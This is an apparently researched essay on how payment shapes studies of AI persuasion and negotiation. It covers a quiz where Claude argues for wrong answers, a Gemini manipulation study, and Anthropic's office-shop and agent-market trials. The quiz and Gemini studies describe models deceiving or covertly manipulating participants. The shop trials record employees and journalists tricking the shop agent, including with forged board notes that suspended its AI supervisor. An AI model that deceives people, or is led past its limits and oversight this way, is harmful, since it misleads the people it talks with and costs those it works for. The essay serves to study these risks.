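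The transcripts suggest that many human persuaders did not try very hard. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. When one quiz taker asked a human persuader how confident they were, the persuader replied only "very". Some may also have disliked lying for a small prize, whereas Claude's instructions described lying as part of the fun of a game everyone had agreed to play. The human baseline is better than an unpaid one but still fairly weak, especially for wrong answers.

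Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that Claude changed quiz takers' earnings, but they report accuracy, not amounts of money. The 708 quiz takers with a persuader shared £500 regardless of how well they did, so persuasion could change who won a prize but not the average prize. Each person also faced a mixture of honest and misleading persuasion, so nobody's prize reflects the effect of deception alone. If the researchers had paid £1 for every right answer, someone whom Claude tried to mislead on all ten questions would have lost about £1.51 on average.

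The paper's main description of the bonuses makes them sound closer to payment per answer than they were, and the number of prizes appears only in the appendix. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of incentives in studies of human decisions made with AI, treats documenting a payment scheme as part of designing it. In this study, those details affect how strongly we can say the payments motivated participants.

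### Why each side needs a reason to try

A prize for accuracy works much like an induced value. The researchers decide what a right answer is worth, and the persuader can change only the quiz taker's belief about which answer is right. A quiz taker on a flat fee loses no money by accepting a false answer. She may agree out of politeness or because arguing is tiring, and the researchers would count this as persuasion. The two-minute minimum also helped, since quiz takers could not finish sooner by agreeing at once.

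If human persuaders are not paid, an AI may win only because they are not trying. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that some earlier comparisons offered people as little as 50 cents per success, and others offered nothing.

However, the experiment had no group without these payments, so it doesn't show whether Claude's 7.6-point lead in compliance would have been larger or smaller if everyone had received a flat fee. Finding out would require four groups, with either Claude or human persuaders, and with or without performance pay. Given the spread of results in this experiment, reliably detecting that payment had halved Claude's lead would take about 850 quiz takers in each group.

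Comparing separate studies can't show whether payment reduces an AI's lead over human persuaders. Schoenegger and colleagues cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and others. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, its odds of increasing their agreement were 81.7 percent higher than a human debater's. In the paid quiz, Claude's odds of compliance were only about 40 percent higher than a human persuader's. But the studies also used different models and topics, and the debaters reported their own agreement with no money at stake, so payment is only one possible reason for the smaller lead.

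### When listeners stopped believing Claude

On the first question, compliance was about 13 points higher with Claude than with human persuaders. This lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders did not become less persuasive, and Claude's decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer.

Quiz takers may have learned to distrust Claude. Their compliance was 60.5 percent after they had confidently kept to a right answer that Claude argued against, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Compliance barely differed when the persuader was human, which suggests that the gap with Claude did not arise simply because the people who resisted it knew more.

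Prizes for accuracy give people a reason to keep track of who misleads them, so an unpaid group might have learned more slowly. Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time, and a shop's agent that lied only occasionally could be much harder to catch.

Knowing that the partner was an AI probably doesn't explain the decline. Of the people paired with Claude, 91 percent recognized that it was an AI, but 51 percent of those paired with a human also thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied about as often as the others.

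In a follow-up with the same payments, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3 and 185 took it alone. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the types of question that appeared in both experiments. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers, with 34.7 percent compliance compared with 28.2 percent for the human persuaders. This is weaker evidence than the Claude result because the researchers did not randomly assign people to face DeepSeek or a human.

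### Better-paid persuaders

The most obvious objection to the quiz is that a small chance of £10 can't show what motivated people can do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, offered persuaders much more to change people's views on British policy issues, in competition with AI systems doing the same task. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

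| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Performance pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 | Up to £1,000, plus about £8 per conversation | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | Up to £1,000, plus about £10 per conversation | The same 8 hours of research, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |

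The bonus for each conversation was £15 multiplied by the ratio of the persuader's effect to the AI's. Since the AI moved opinions by about 13 points in the first of these studies, each extra point earned the persuader about £1.15 per conversation, a much stronger incentive to write another paragraph than the quiz offered.

The AI nevertheless beat random laypeople by 8.2 points and coached debaters by 4.1. Pay rose along with skill and preparation, so the table can't isolate the effect of pay. But the results make it unlikely that lack of effort explains the whole gap between AI and people.

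Speed seems to explain much of the AI's remaining advantage. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a text chat, then, the human baseline partly measures how fast people can write. A shop that plans to use an unrestricted agent may still want to test the faster version, since customers will face that one.

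The people whose opinions the researchers measured had no money at stake, and paying them for a "correct" opinion on policy would make no sense. In a separate study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations to Save the Children, which are harder to dismiss as polite agreement because the donors gave up money. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

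### Beliefs and bonuses

Many studies of manipulation still rely on what people say. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants earned $12 an hour and talked with an AI about fictional everyday situations, so they lost nothing by being manipulated. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) measured how 233 people's ratings of options changed after a conversation. Such ratings can show that an AI influenced someone, but not what that person would give up as a result.

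In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both beliefs and choices about money. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model secretly tried to steer participants on public policy, investments or food supplements, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants could give up part of a bonus for a related cause or a supplement trial, or stake an extra bonus on an investment strategy.

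The table compares the cards with the version of Gemini instructed to use manipulative tactics. The belief columns cover only people who initially disagreed with the side the model or the cards promoted.

| Topic | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: Gemini | Committed money: cards | Committed money: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
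| Supplements | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini's effect on money was smaller than its effect on beliefs for every topic, and statistically significant only for investments. This is a good reason not to treat a change in opinion as a change in spending. But it doesn't prove that real stakes make people harder to persuade, because the money and belief questions were also about different things. Someone may come to support a policy without wanting to pay a group that lobbies for it.

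Even the investment result is hard to interpret as manipulation. In Britain, participants could keep an extra £1 or stake it on their own final strategy. The stake became £2 if the strategy did well, stayed at £1 if it barely moved, and fell to 50p if it did badly. If good and bad results each had a 40 percent chance, staking the pound would gain 20p on average. Gemini may therefore have encouraged some people to accept a good bet. A participant who resisted its advice could also stake the pound on the strategy she preferred.

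Akbulut and colleagues call the experiment incentive-compatible, but the charities, funds and supplements were invented, and no investment took place. Only participants who believed the story had a reason to choose carefully. Experimental economists generally avoid such deception, partly because people who discover that one study's stakes were fictional may not trust researchers' promises in the next.

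In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity, and promised that there was no deception. People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The differences were not statistically significant, although participants found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than a person's. Neither ChatGPT nor the human advisers had been asked to push for a particular donation, and in both groups the advisers who suggested an amount recommended about £36 on average.

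ChatGPT may still have had an effect, since the 95 percent interval for the difference between its group and the group without advice runs from roughly −£10 to £1. The expected stakes were also smaller than £97. If one winner was drawn from the roughly 420 people who made this choice, keeping another £10 was worth only about 2p on average. Even with a one-in-four chance of playing for real money, Sefton's dictators behaved much like those playing for hypothetical money.

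Guaranteed payment doesn't help much if the sum is trivial. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals by people and AI. In one of its experiments, participants could donate from a 10-cent bonus and gave away 71 percent of it on average, whereas Maier and colleagues' participants who received no advice gave 31 percent of the £97. The appeals probably account for some of the difference, but participants also had little to lose by donating from 10 cents.

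### From a quiz answer to a price

A buyer normally knows that a seller gains from a higher price. Quiz takers got only a hint that their partner's input might not help, and Gemini's goals were also secret. People who know of a conflict of interest may discount what an agent tells them, although disclosing the conflict doesn't always have this effect. In the eBook experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. However, a label is a weaker warning than knowing that every extra dollar you pay goes to the other side.

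Bargaining also carries the risk of an impasse. A quiz taker can reject everything a persuader says and still choose the right answer, but a buyer can't get a camera for 70 unless the seller agrees. Suppose the camera is worth 100 to her, and an AI seller asks 86 and says another customer will pay that price. If she accepts, she gains 14 points. If she refuses and the claim is false, she buys the camera for 70 and gains 30. If she refuses and the claim is true, she gains nothing. She should refuse only if she thinks the claim is more than 47 percent likely to be false.

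Knowing that the seller profits from the claim should make the buyer more skeptical, while the risk of losing the camera should make her more willing to give in. Claude's 15-point effect on quiz accuracy therefore can't be converted into an effect on prices, and Claude could be either more or less influential in a negotiation than in the quiz. The quiz also doesn't measure exploitability, because nobody had a reason to talk Claude into anything. Researchers could add the conflict of interest to a quiz by telling participants that the persuader earns money whenever they choose the assigned answer. To add the risk of an impasse, they would need an agent that can refuse to sell.

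## Tests with real goods and Claude as shopkeeper or trading agent

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent running an office shop could refuse to sell, and customers kept whatever they persuaded it to give them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius chose the goods, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

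### Losses in the first phase

Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used the discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, a small, very dense block of metal. One employee's lighthearted request for a cube had started a trend, and Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking their cost. The shop's net value fell over the month, most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

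One employee questioned giving staff a 25 percent discount when 99 percent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, so customers could repeat a trick that had already worked.

Persuasion doesn't explain all of the poor results. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it for free, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. The shop's total loss is therefore a poor measure of exploitability, because it combines losses from persuasion with losses from bad management.

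A shop's records can help separate the two. If a cube costs the shop $60 and a customer talks the price down to $45, the shop loses $15, whatever the customer thinks a cube is worth. The seller's result is then as easy to calculate as in an induced-value experiment. But we still don't know how much the customer gained, or what she would have paid if Claudius had refused to lower the price.

Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than a human manager would have, but no human ran the shop for comparison. A human manager might also have given colleagues discounts, or colleagues might have been too embarrassed to keep asking a human for them.

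### Better results and tired customers

In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the original model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before giving a quote. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but Anthropic considers it one of the most effective changes. The shop also opened in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even the most popular items.

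Claudius also got a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25 percent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2.50, while a full refund costs it $10, so customers were not necessarily getting less from the shop. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times that many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses.

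The customers had changed too. Anthropic mentions that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Suppose they asked for discounts half as often as before, and the agents granted 40 percent of requests instead of all. Discounts would fall by 80 percent, but only partly because the agents had improved. Counting requests as well as discounts would show how much each change contributed.

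Employees moved on to other tricks, some of which would barely show up in the accounts. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius believed this, then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. Another employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered months later. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

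### Journalists as customers

Anthropic noticed that employees were testing Claudius less and suspected that the novelty had worn off, so it let Wall Street Journal journalists try the setups from both phases. Stern (2025), in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, reported that Claudius gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the test lasted three weeks, and Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

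PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how the nearly 70 journalists twice got Claudius to cut every price to zero. They first persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots", and the second time showed it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Within days of the start, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, according to a passage from Stern's article in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. The journalists had talked it into buying the PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes".

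A new PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either the limit had changed or someone approved the purchase. If someone approved it, the giveaway was partly a failure of human supervision. A study of exploitability should record such approvals, because where they are required, the results depend on the staff as well as the agent.

The headline of Stern's article puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, while PYMNTS says that Claudius ended more than $1,000 in the red. The two publications may have used figures from different dates or counted the starting balance differently.

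Since the forged notes targeted the AI supervisor, the second collapse in prices probably happened under the improved setup. That setup had been making money when its customers were employees who were tired of testing it, but it failed within three weeks of serving new customers. The journalists may have been better at deceiving Claudius as well as more eager to try. Either way, the shop's improvement in Anthropic's offices was a poor predictor of how it would do with other customers.

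The number of customers may have mattered too. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that the shop agent was very good at a single task but became somewhat overwhelmed when people asked it for a hundred things at once. An experiment that gives each participant a separate copy of an agent would not reveal this weakness.

### Why people tried to fool the shop

Unlike the visitors in the unpaid car negotiations, these customers could keep what they won. Yet money was probably a minor motive, since even a loss of $1,000 comes to only about $15 for each of the 70 journalists. And when someone talked Claudius into setting every price to zero, everyone could take the free stock, so a journalist who wanted only snacks could have left the persuading to a colleague.

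Amusement and professional interest are better explanations. Anthropic says its employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, and describes them as having fun in the second phase. Many presumably also wanted to find flaws in their company's product. Stern writes that journalists worked in small groups and "collectively tried to outsmart" Claudius. They also had a story to write, which would be more interesting if Claudius gave away a games console than if it sold chips at a modest profit.

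In Smith's terms, the goods were real but the money customers saved did not dominate their other motives. Here those motives, such as amusement, made people try harder, whereas boredom in an unpaid laboratory study makes them give up. But amusement fades, as it did among Anthropic's employees, and researchers can't keep it equal for two agents. If they test one agent in January and another in June with the same customers, the second may look more robust only because the customers have stopped trying.

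Customers who play for fun may also prefer entertaining tricks, such as ordering a live fish, to profitable ones. A thief would rather have a small discount on every order that nobody notices. Neither the employees nor the journalists earned anything for searching systematically, so they had little reason to look for dull weaknesses or to repeat a successful trick until they knew how often it worked. The published accounts describe successes but don't count failed attempts.

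The 70 journalists shared a Slack channel and one shop, so a message from one could change prices for all. This makes the trial closer to a single observation than to 70 independent tests for estimating how often newsrooms would ruin such a shop.

### Agents that trade for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents did all the haggling. In December 2025, 69 employees spent up to ten minutes telling Claude which belongings they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy, and at what prices. An agent then traded for each of them on Slack, and the employees could not approve deals or intervene. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

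Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid as a gift card after adding the value of sales and subtracting the cost of purchases. Someone whose agent bought a bicycle for $65 and sold a picture for $10 would receive the bicycle and a $45 card. The stakes were salient because each dollar on the price changed the card by a dollar. It is less certain that they were dominant, because some participants cared more about how colleagues saw them. One told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler".

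Four versions of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees could watch one market of each kind on Slack. They later saw their results from all four and answered a survey before Anthropic revealed that one of the all-Opus markets was real.

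Keeping this secret gave participants a reason to take every market seriously. The same interview guided a participant's agent in all four, so careless answers could cost her money whichever one was real. She also had no reason to dismiss three of them as make-believe when she compared the results. This resembles random-round payment, although Anthropic seems to have chosen the real market in advance rather than at random. That difference doesn't weaken the incentive, because participants couldn't tell which market would count.

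The survey gave people less reason to think hard, because their answers did not affect what they received. Anthropic could have picked two of the four markets and one participant at random, then carried out whichever market that participant had ranked higher. This would have given everyone a reason to rank the markets honestly, though a weak one, because each person would have had only a one in 69 chance of deciding.

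### The stronger model's advantage

The table compares Opus with Haiku. The price estimates come from items that sold in more than one market, so they compare the same goods.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
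| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so Opus gained about 13 percent as a seller and 12 percent as a buyer. The difference was much larger for some items. Opus opened at $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and sold it for $35. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

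Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the table's $2.45 estimate for the effect of having a weaker buyer. The rest may be due to differences in the goods sold, which these averages don't account for. The table's estimates also depend on which deals the agents chose to make. Anthropic acknowledges that these estimates may overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

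Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the gain. Buyers who gave it paid no less than other buyers. But participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for tough bargaining may have differed in other ways. Researchers would have to assign the instructions at random to isolate their effect.

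### Did owners notice?

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The best evidence comes from 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This split is consistent with chance, but the 95 percent interval for the share who preferred Opus runs from about 42 to 76 percent, so the sample is too small to distinguish indifference from a strong preference for the better agent.

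The fairness ratings are even less informative. Participants rated each deal from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an agent that took advantage of people in both roles would also average about 4, because the high and low ratings would cancel out.

The loss from having a weaker model may also have been too small to notice. The 69 people made 186 deals, so each person took part in about five. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker model would have cost its owner about $14 in total across purchases and sales. Getting a bicycle they wanted rather than a poster they didn't could easily have mattered more to them. People might notice a larger loss on a car, where the price is easier to compare with other offers.

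One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. That purchase counts as a completed deal, and the price may even have been good, so the extra two deals per person are weak evidence that Opus better served the people it represented. Anthropic found that 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service, but the question was hypothetical.

### Swapping books

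Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later experiment that made it easier to check whether agents got what their owners wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes. Their agents then bargained over the books. Participants also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with one made by that person's agent.

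Ten books make 45 pairs, and for each pair the researchers could check whether the agent and its owner ranked the same book higher. Agents agreed with their owners on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, compared with about 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic fairly calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but agents with this accuracy could still make many bad trades. If an agent swapped a randomly chosen book for another it ranked higher, its owner would prefer the original 39 percent of the time. Agents may do better when they see a large difference between two books.

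The rankings also help separate poor bargaining from poor information. For example, an agent might swap a biography for a crime novel because it thinks its owner prefers crime novels. If she prefers biographies, the trade leaves her worse off even if the agent bargained well. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. Talking to owners for longer might therefore help more than teaching agents to bargain better.

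The researchers then reran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This supports the result from Project Deal and has the advantage that the researchers changed the instructions themselves. Reruns make agents easy to compare because the owners' tastes and the available books stay the same. But they add no new people, so they can't show whether the result would hold for other groups. They also can't show how owners would react to a weaker agent, for example by giving it more detailed instructions.

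### Real wishes or known values

Every good in these experiments had a home-grown value. In an induced-value experiment, the researchers could have told each agent that a bicycle was worth exactly 100 points to its owner, leaving the agent nothing to find out. Project Swap suggests that this would remove the most difficult part of the job. It would also rule out mistakes like the second snowboard, because participants have no tastes in imaginary goods for an agent to misunderstand.

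The disadvantage of home-grown values is that researchers can't tell from the price alone who gained from a deal. For example, Haiku sold a folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same one for $65. The values in this table are invented, but the recorded prices fit all three cases.

| Worth to seller | Worth to buyer | Seller's gain at $38 and $65 | Buyer's gain at $38 and $65 |
|---|---|---|---|
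| $20 | $80 | $18, $45 | $42, $15 |
| $50 | $80 | −$12, $15 | $42, $15 |
| $20 | $60 | $18, $45 | $22, −$5 |

In the first case, both prices benefited both people. In the second, Haiku sold the bicycle for less than it was worth to its owner. In the third, Opus charged the buyer more than the bicycle was worth to him. Opus earned the seller $27 more in every case, so researchers can compare two agents on the same item without knowing how much the buyer or seller values it. They need those values to tell how much of the surplus an agent obtained, or whether a failed negotiation was a mistake.

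Project Deal's interviews asked sellers for a minimum price, but their answers may not be the lowest prices they would accept. An owner who would accept $20 has a reason to say $30 if she expects her agent to treat the figure as a firm limit, since this might get her a better price. Other owners may not have thought about their minimum. Ranking books, as in Project Swap, doesn't require people to name a price, but it shows only which book someone prefers and not by how much.

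Researchers can give owners a reason to state their true minimum by offering to buy a few randomly chosen items at a randomly drawn price. The owner sells if the price is at least the minimum she stated. Suppose her bicycle is worth $40 to her. If she says $50, she misses a $5 gain when the draw is $45. If she says $30, she has to sell at a $5 loss when the draw is $35. Her best answer is $40. However, nearly half of the people in the experiment with the $2 card seemed to misunderstand a rule like this. A misunderstanding would be harder to detect with a used bicycle, because only the owner knows what it is worth to her.

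## How missing incentives bias each measure

None of the main studies of people and AI negotiators had paid and unpaid participants bargain with the same agent. The table compares these studies by what participants had at stake. In the most recent, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided points and believed that some players were AI, although all were people. Where researchers paid for one randomly drawn round or game, the third column gives the average value before the draw.

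| Study | What people earned | Worth of a better result | Who received the AI's money | Faced the AI directly? | Did pay vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sale, Schneider and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | Yes | No |
| Osaka bargaining, Fu and colleagues | 500 yen plus points from one round | 4 yen a point, or 2 with a beneficiary | Nobody, or possibly a participant | Yes | Only as a side effect |
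| Chip trading, Qian and colleagues | $4 plus gains from one game | 50 cents per extra dollar gained | Nobody | No | No |
| Property sale, Zhu and colleagues | Course credit and a lottery for closing a deal | Nothing | Nobody | Yes | No |
| Quiz, Schoenegger and colleagues | £5 and a chance of £10 | About 80p per right answer for an average quiz taker | The AI had no earnings | Yes | No |
| Policy debates, Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuaders: £12 to £30 an hour plus bonuses | About £1.15 per point for expert persuaders, nothing for listeners | The AI had no earnings | Yes | Yes, along with skill and training |
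| Office shop, Anthropic | Discounts and free goods | The full saving | The shop | Yes | No |
| Employee market, Anthropic | A $100 gift card, adjusted for trades, plus goods | $1 per dollar on the price | The agent's owner | No | No |
| Three-player bargaining, Godazgar and colleagues | About £6 an hour plus points from one round | At most 2.6p a point | The person behind the AI label | No | No |

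Pay never varied without something else also changing, so these studies can't show how much it affects the results. We have to infer the likely direction of each bias by considering what people would do differently without pay, using some evidence from experiments on bargaining between people.

### A simple model of effort

Cox and Sadiraj point out that researchers want to see what a participant would choose if she didn't mind the effort. Her actual choice also depends on how much she minds it, which the researchers can't observe.

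Suppose a buyer who haggles with an AI seller for *e* minutes gains *a*√*e* points, so each extra minute brings less than the one before. Each point is worth *w* dollars to her in pay and *b* dollars in enjoyment, and each minute costs her *c* dollars in effort and boredom. She chooses *e* to maximize

(*w* + *b*)*a*√*e* − *ce*.

She stops when the burden of another moment of haggling equals its benefit, which happens when √*e* = *a*(*w* + *b*)/(2*c*). Her gain is then *a*²(*w* + *b*)/(2*c*) points.

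Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 2 cents and *c* is 20 cents. Without pay, the buyer haggles for 15 seconds and gains 5 points. At 10 cents a point, she haggles for nine minutes and gains 30. The table shows the results for buyers who enjoy haggling more. In the last column, the seller opens at 90 and never goes below 60.

| Enjoyment per point | Gain without pay | Gain at 10 cents a point | Gains without and with pay if the seller concedes at most 30 |
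|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 5 | 30 | 5 and 30 |
| 12 cents | 30 | 55 | 30 and 30 |
| 50 cents | 125 | 150 | 30 and 30 |

In the formula, pay adds 25 points however much the buyer enjoys haggling. This multiplies the gain by six for the buyer who barely enjoys it, and by only 1.2 for the one who enjoys it most. Real agents also have a limit on how many points they can concede. A buyer who enjoys each point as much as 12 cents already gets the seller down to 60 without being paid, so paying her doesn't get the seller any lower.

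The model is only a guide to the direction of average effects. In the model, enjoyment is fixed, but a small payment can reduce it. If 1 cent a point lowered her enjoyment from 2 cents to half a cent, her gain would fall from 5 points to 3.75. The model also predicts that pay widens the gap between skilled and unskilled hagglers, because skilled people gain more from each extra minute. But in most experiments, pay made results less varied.

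### Exploitability

An unpaid study will usually understate how exploitable an agent is. Suppose a shop tests a strict agent that never goes below 85 and a lenient one that will drop to 60 if the buyer persists. Both open at 90. Unpaid buyers who stop after saving 5 points pay 85 to either agent, so the two look equally robust. Buyers who earn 10 cents for each point they save still pay the strict agent 85, but pay the lenient one only 60. Gneezy suggests that money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, but in this example the effect appears only when buyers are paid.

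How much pay matters in practice is uncertain. Higher stakes had little effect on offers in most ultimatum games. However, Fu and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Sonnegård in which people making alternating offers did respond to stronger monetary incentives. Neither kind of experiment involved haggling by chat, where pay may matter more.

Pay won't remove some causes of weak haggling. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin in which consumers in imagined negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less with an algorithm than with a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. A buyer who believes 85 is the correct price may accept it even when a lower price would earn her money. If real customers share that belief, researchers should not try to change it in participants.

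### What the agent earns

When people lose no money by failing to reach a deal, they reject bad prices more readily than they would with money at stake. This makes a stubborn agent's earnings look too low. But unpaid people also haggle less, which makes a lenient agent's earnings look too high. An unpaid test can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order.

Suppose a camera costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. A firm agent always charges 90. Half of unpaid buyers walk away in annoyance, but only one in twenty paid buyers do, since refusing costs them $1. A lenient agent always closes the deal, at 85 with unpaid buyers and at 60 with paid ones.

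| Agent | Average earnings with unpaid buyers | Average earnings with paid buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 25 | 47.5 |
| Lenient | 45 | 20 |

The shop would choose the lenient agent after the unpaid test and the firm one after the paid test. These numbers are invented, but responders in Slonim and Roth's experiment also rejected fewer low offers when the stakes were higher.

In the car study, visitors broke off about 20 percent of the negotiations, sometimes after reaching a price they were satisfied with. Many would presumably have closed the deal if that had been the only way to collect their savings. If all of these negotiations had ended in a deal, the deal rate would have risen from 60 to 80 percent, and ChatGPT's average earnings would have been a third higher at the same average price.

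The bias can also make the agent look like a better negotiator than it is. Someone on a flat fee who wants to go home will choose whatever ends the session soonest, which may be accepting the agent's price.

Protecting participants from losses can distort their choices even when they are paid. Qian and colleagues set a player's bonus to zero if her chips lost value. A player who was already $1 down could therefore gamble on a trade at no cost. With real losses, she might have traded more cautiously.

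### Persuasive power

An agent arguing for something false looks more persuasive when listeners lose nothing by being wrong. If checking a claim takes effort that a listener values at 10 cents and raises her chance of choosing correctly from 60 to 80 percent, checking is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than 50 cents to her. On a flat fee, checking earns her nothing extra, so she may just agree. When the claim is true, missing incentives could instead make the agent look less persuasive, because a listener who checks the claim has a better reason to follow the agent's advice.

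Pay may matter more for measuring whether people believe a chatbot than for measuring how they bargain, because deciding whether to believe a chatbot is closer to a judgment task. Cox and Sadiraj cite a 2003 review by Hertwig and Ortmann, which found that pay mainly helped in studies of judgments and decisions, while the evidence of no effect came from games and markets.

But paying listeners can make them more careful than people normally are. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, a revised version of the quiz paper, acknowledge that in everyday life people rarely receive immediate cash for being right. A shopper who believes a false claim about a camera loses money, so a study of sales agents should pay listeners for good choices. For political claims, a flat fee is probably more realistic.

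Unpaid human persuaders make an AI's lead look larger than it is, by an amount that depends on why the AI is ahead. Liu and colleagues looked for explanations in the quiz chats. When they considered only the amount of text, it accounted for about 6.5 percentage points of Claude's lead in compliance, with a 95 percent interval from roughly zero to 12. When they added four other features of the language, this estimate fell to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Claude's more frequent use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for another 1.4 points.

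These analyses suggest what better pay might change, though they can't establish what caused Claude's lead. Persuaders who earn more for succeeding have a reason to write more, as far as their typing speed allows, but they won't necessarily sound more certain. Coaching or different instructions might make them sound more certain than extra pay would.

Comparing published paid and unpaid studies won't isolate the effect of pay either, because the studies may also differ in other ways that affect their results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, but a combination of study features explained about 82 percent of the variation between results. For example, conversations were more persuasive than single messages, and health topics produced larger effects than politics.

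### Fairness towards the agent

An agent whose points go to nobody will probably earn less in a study than it would for a real shop, because people have less reason to treat it fairly. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people were much more generous towards machines that earned money for a person, but the three-player experiment suggests that a human beneficiary may not always make so much difference.

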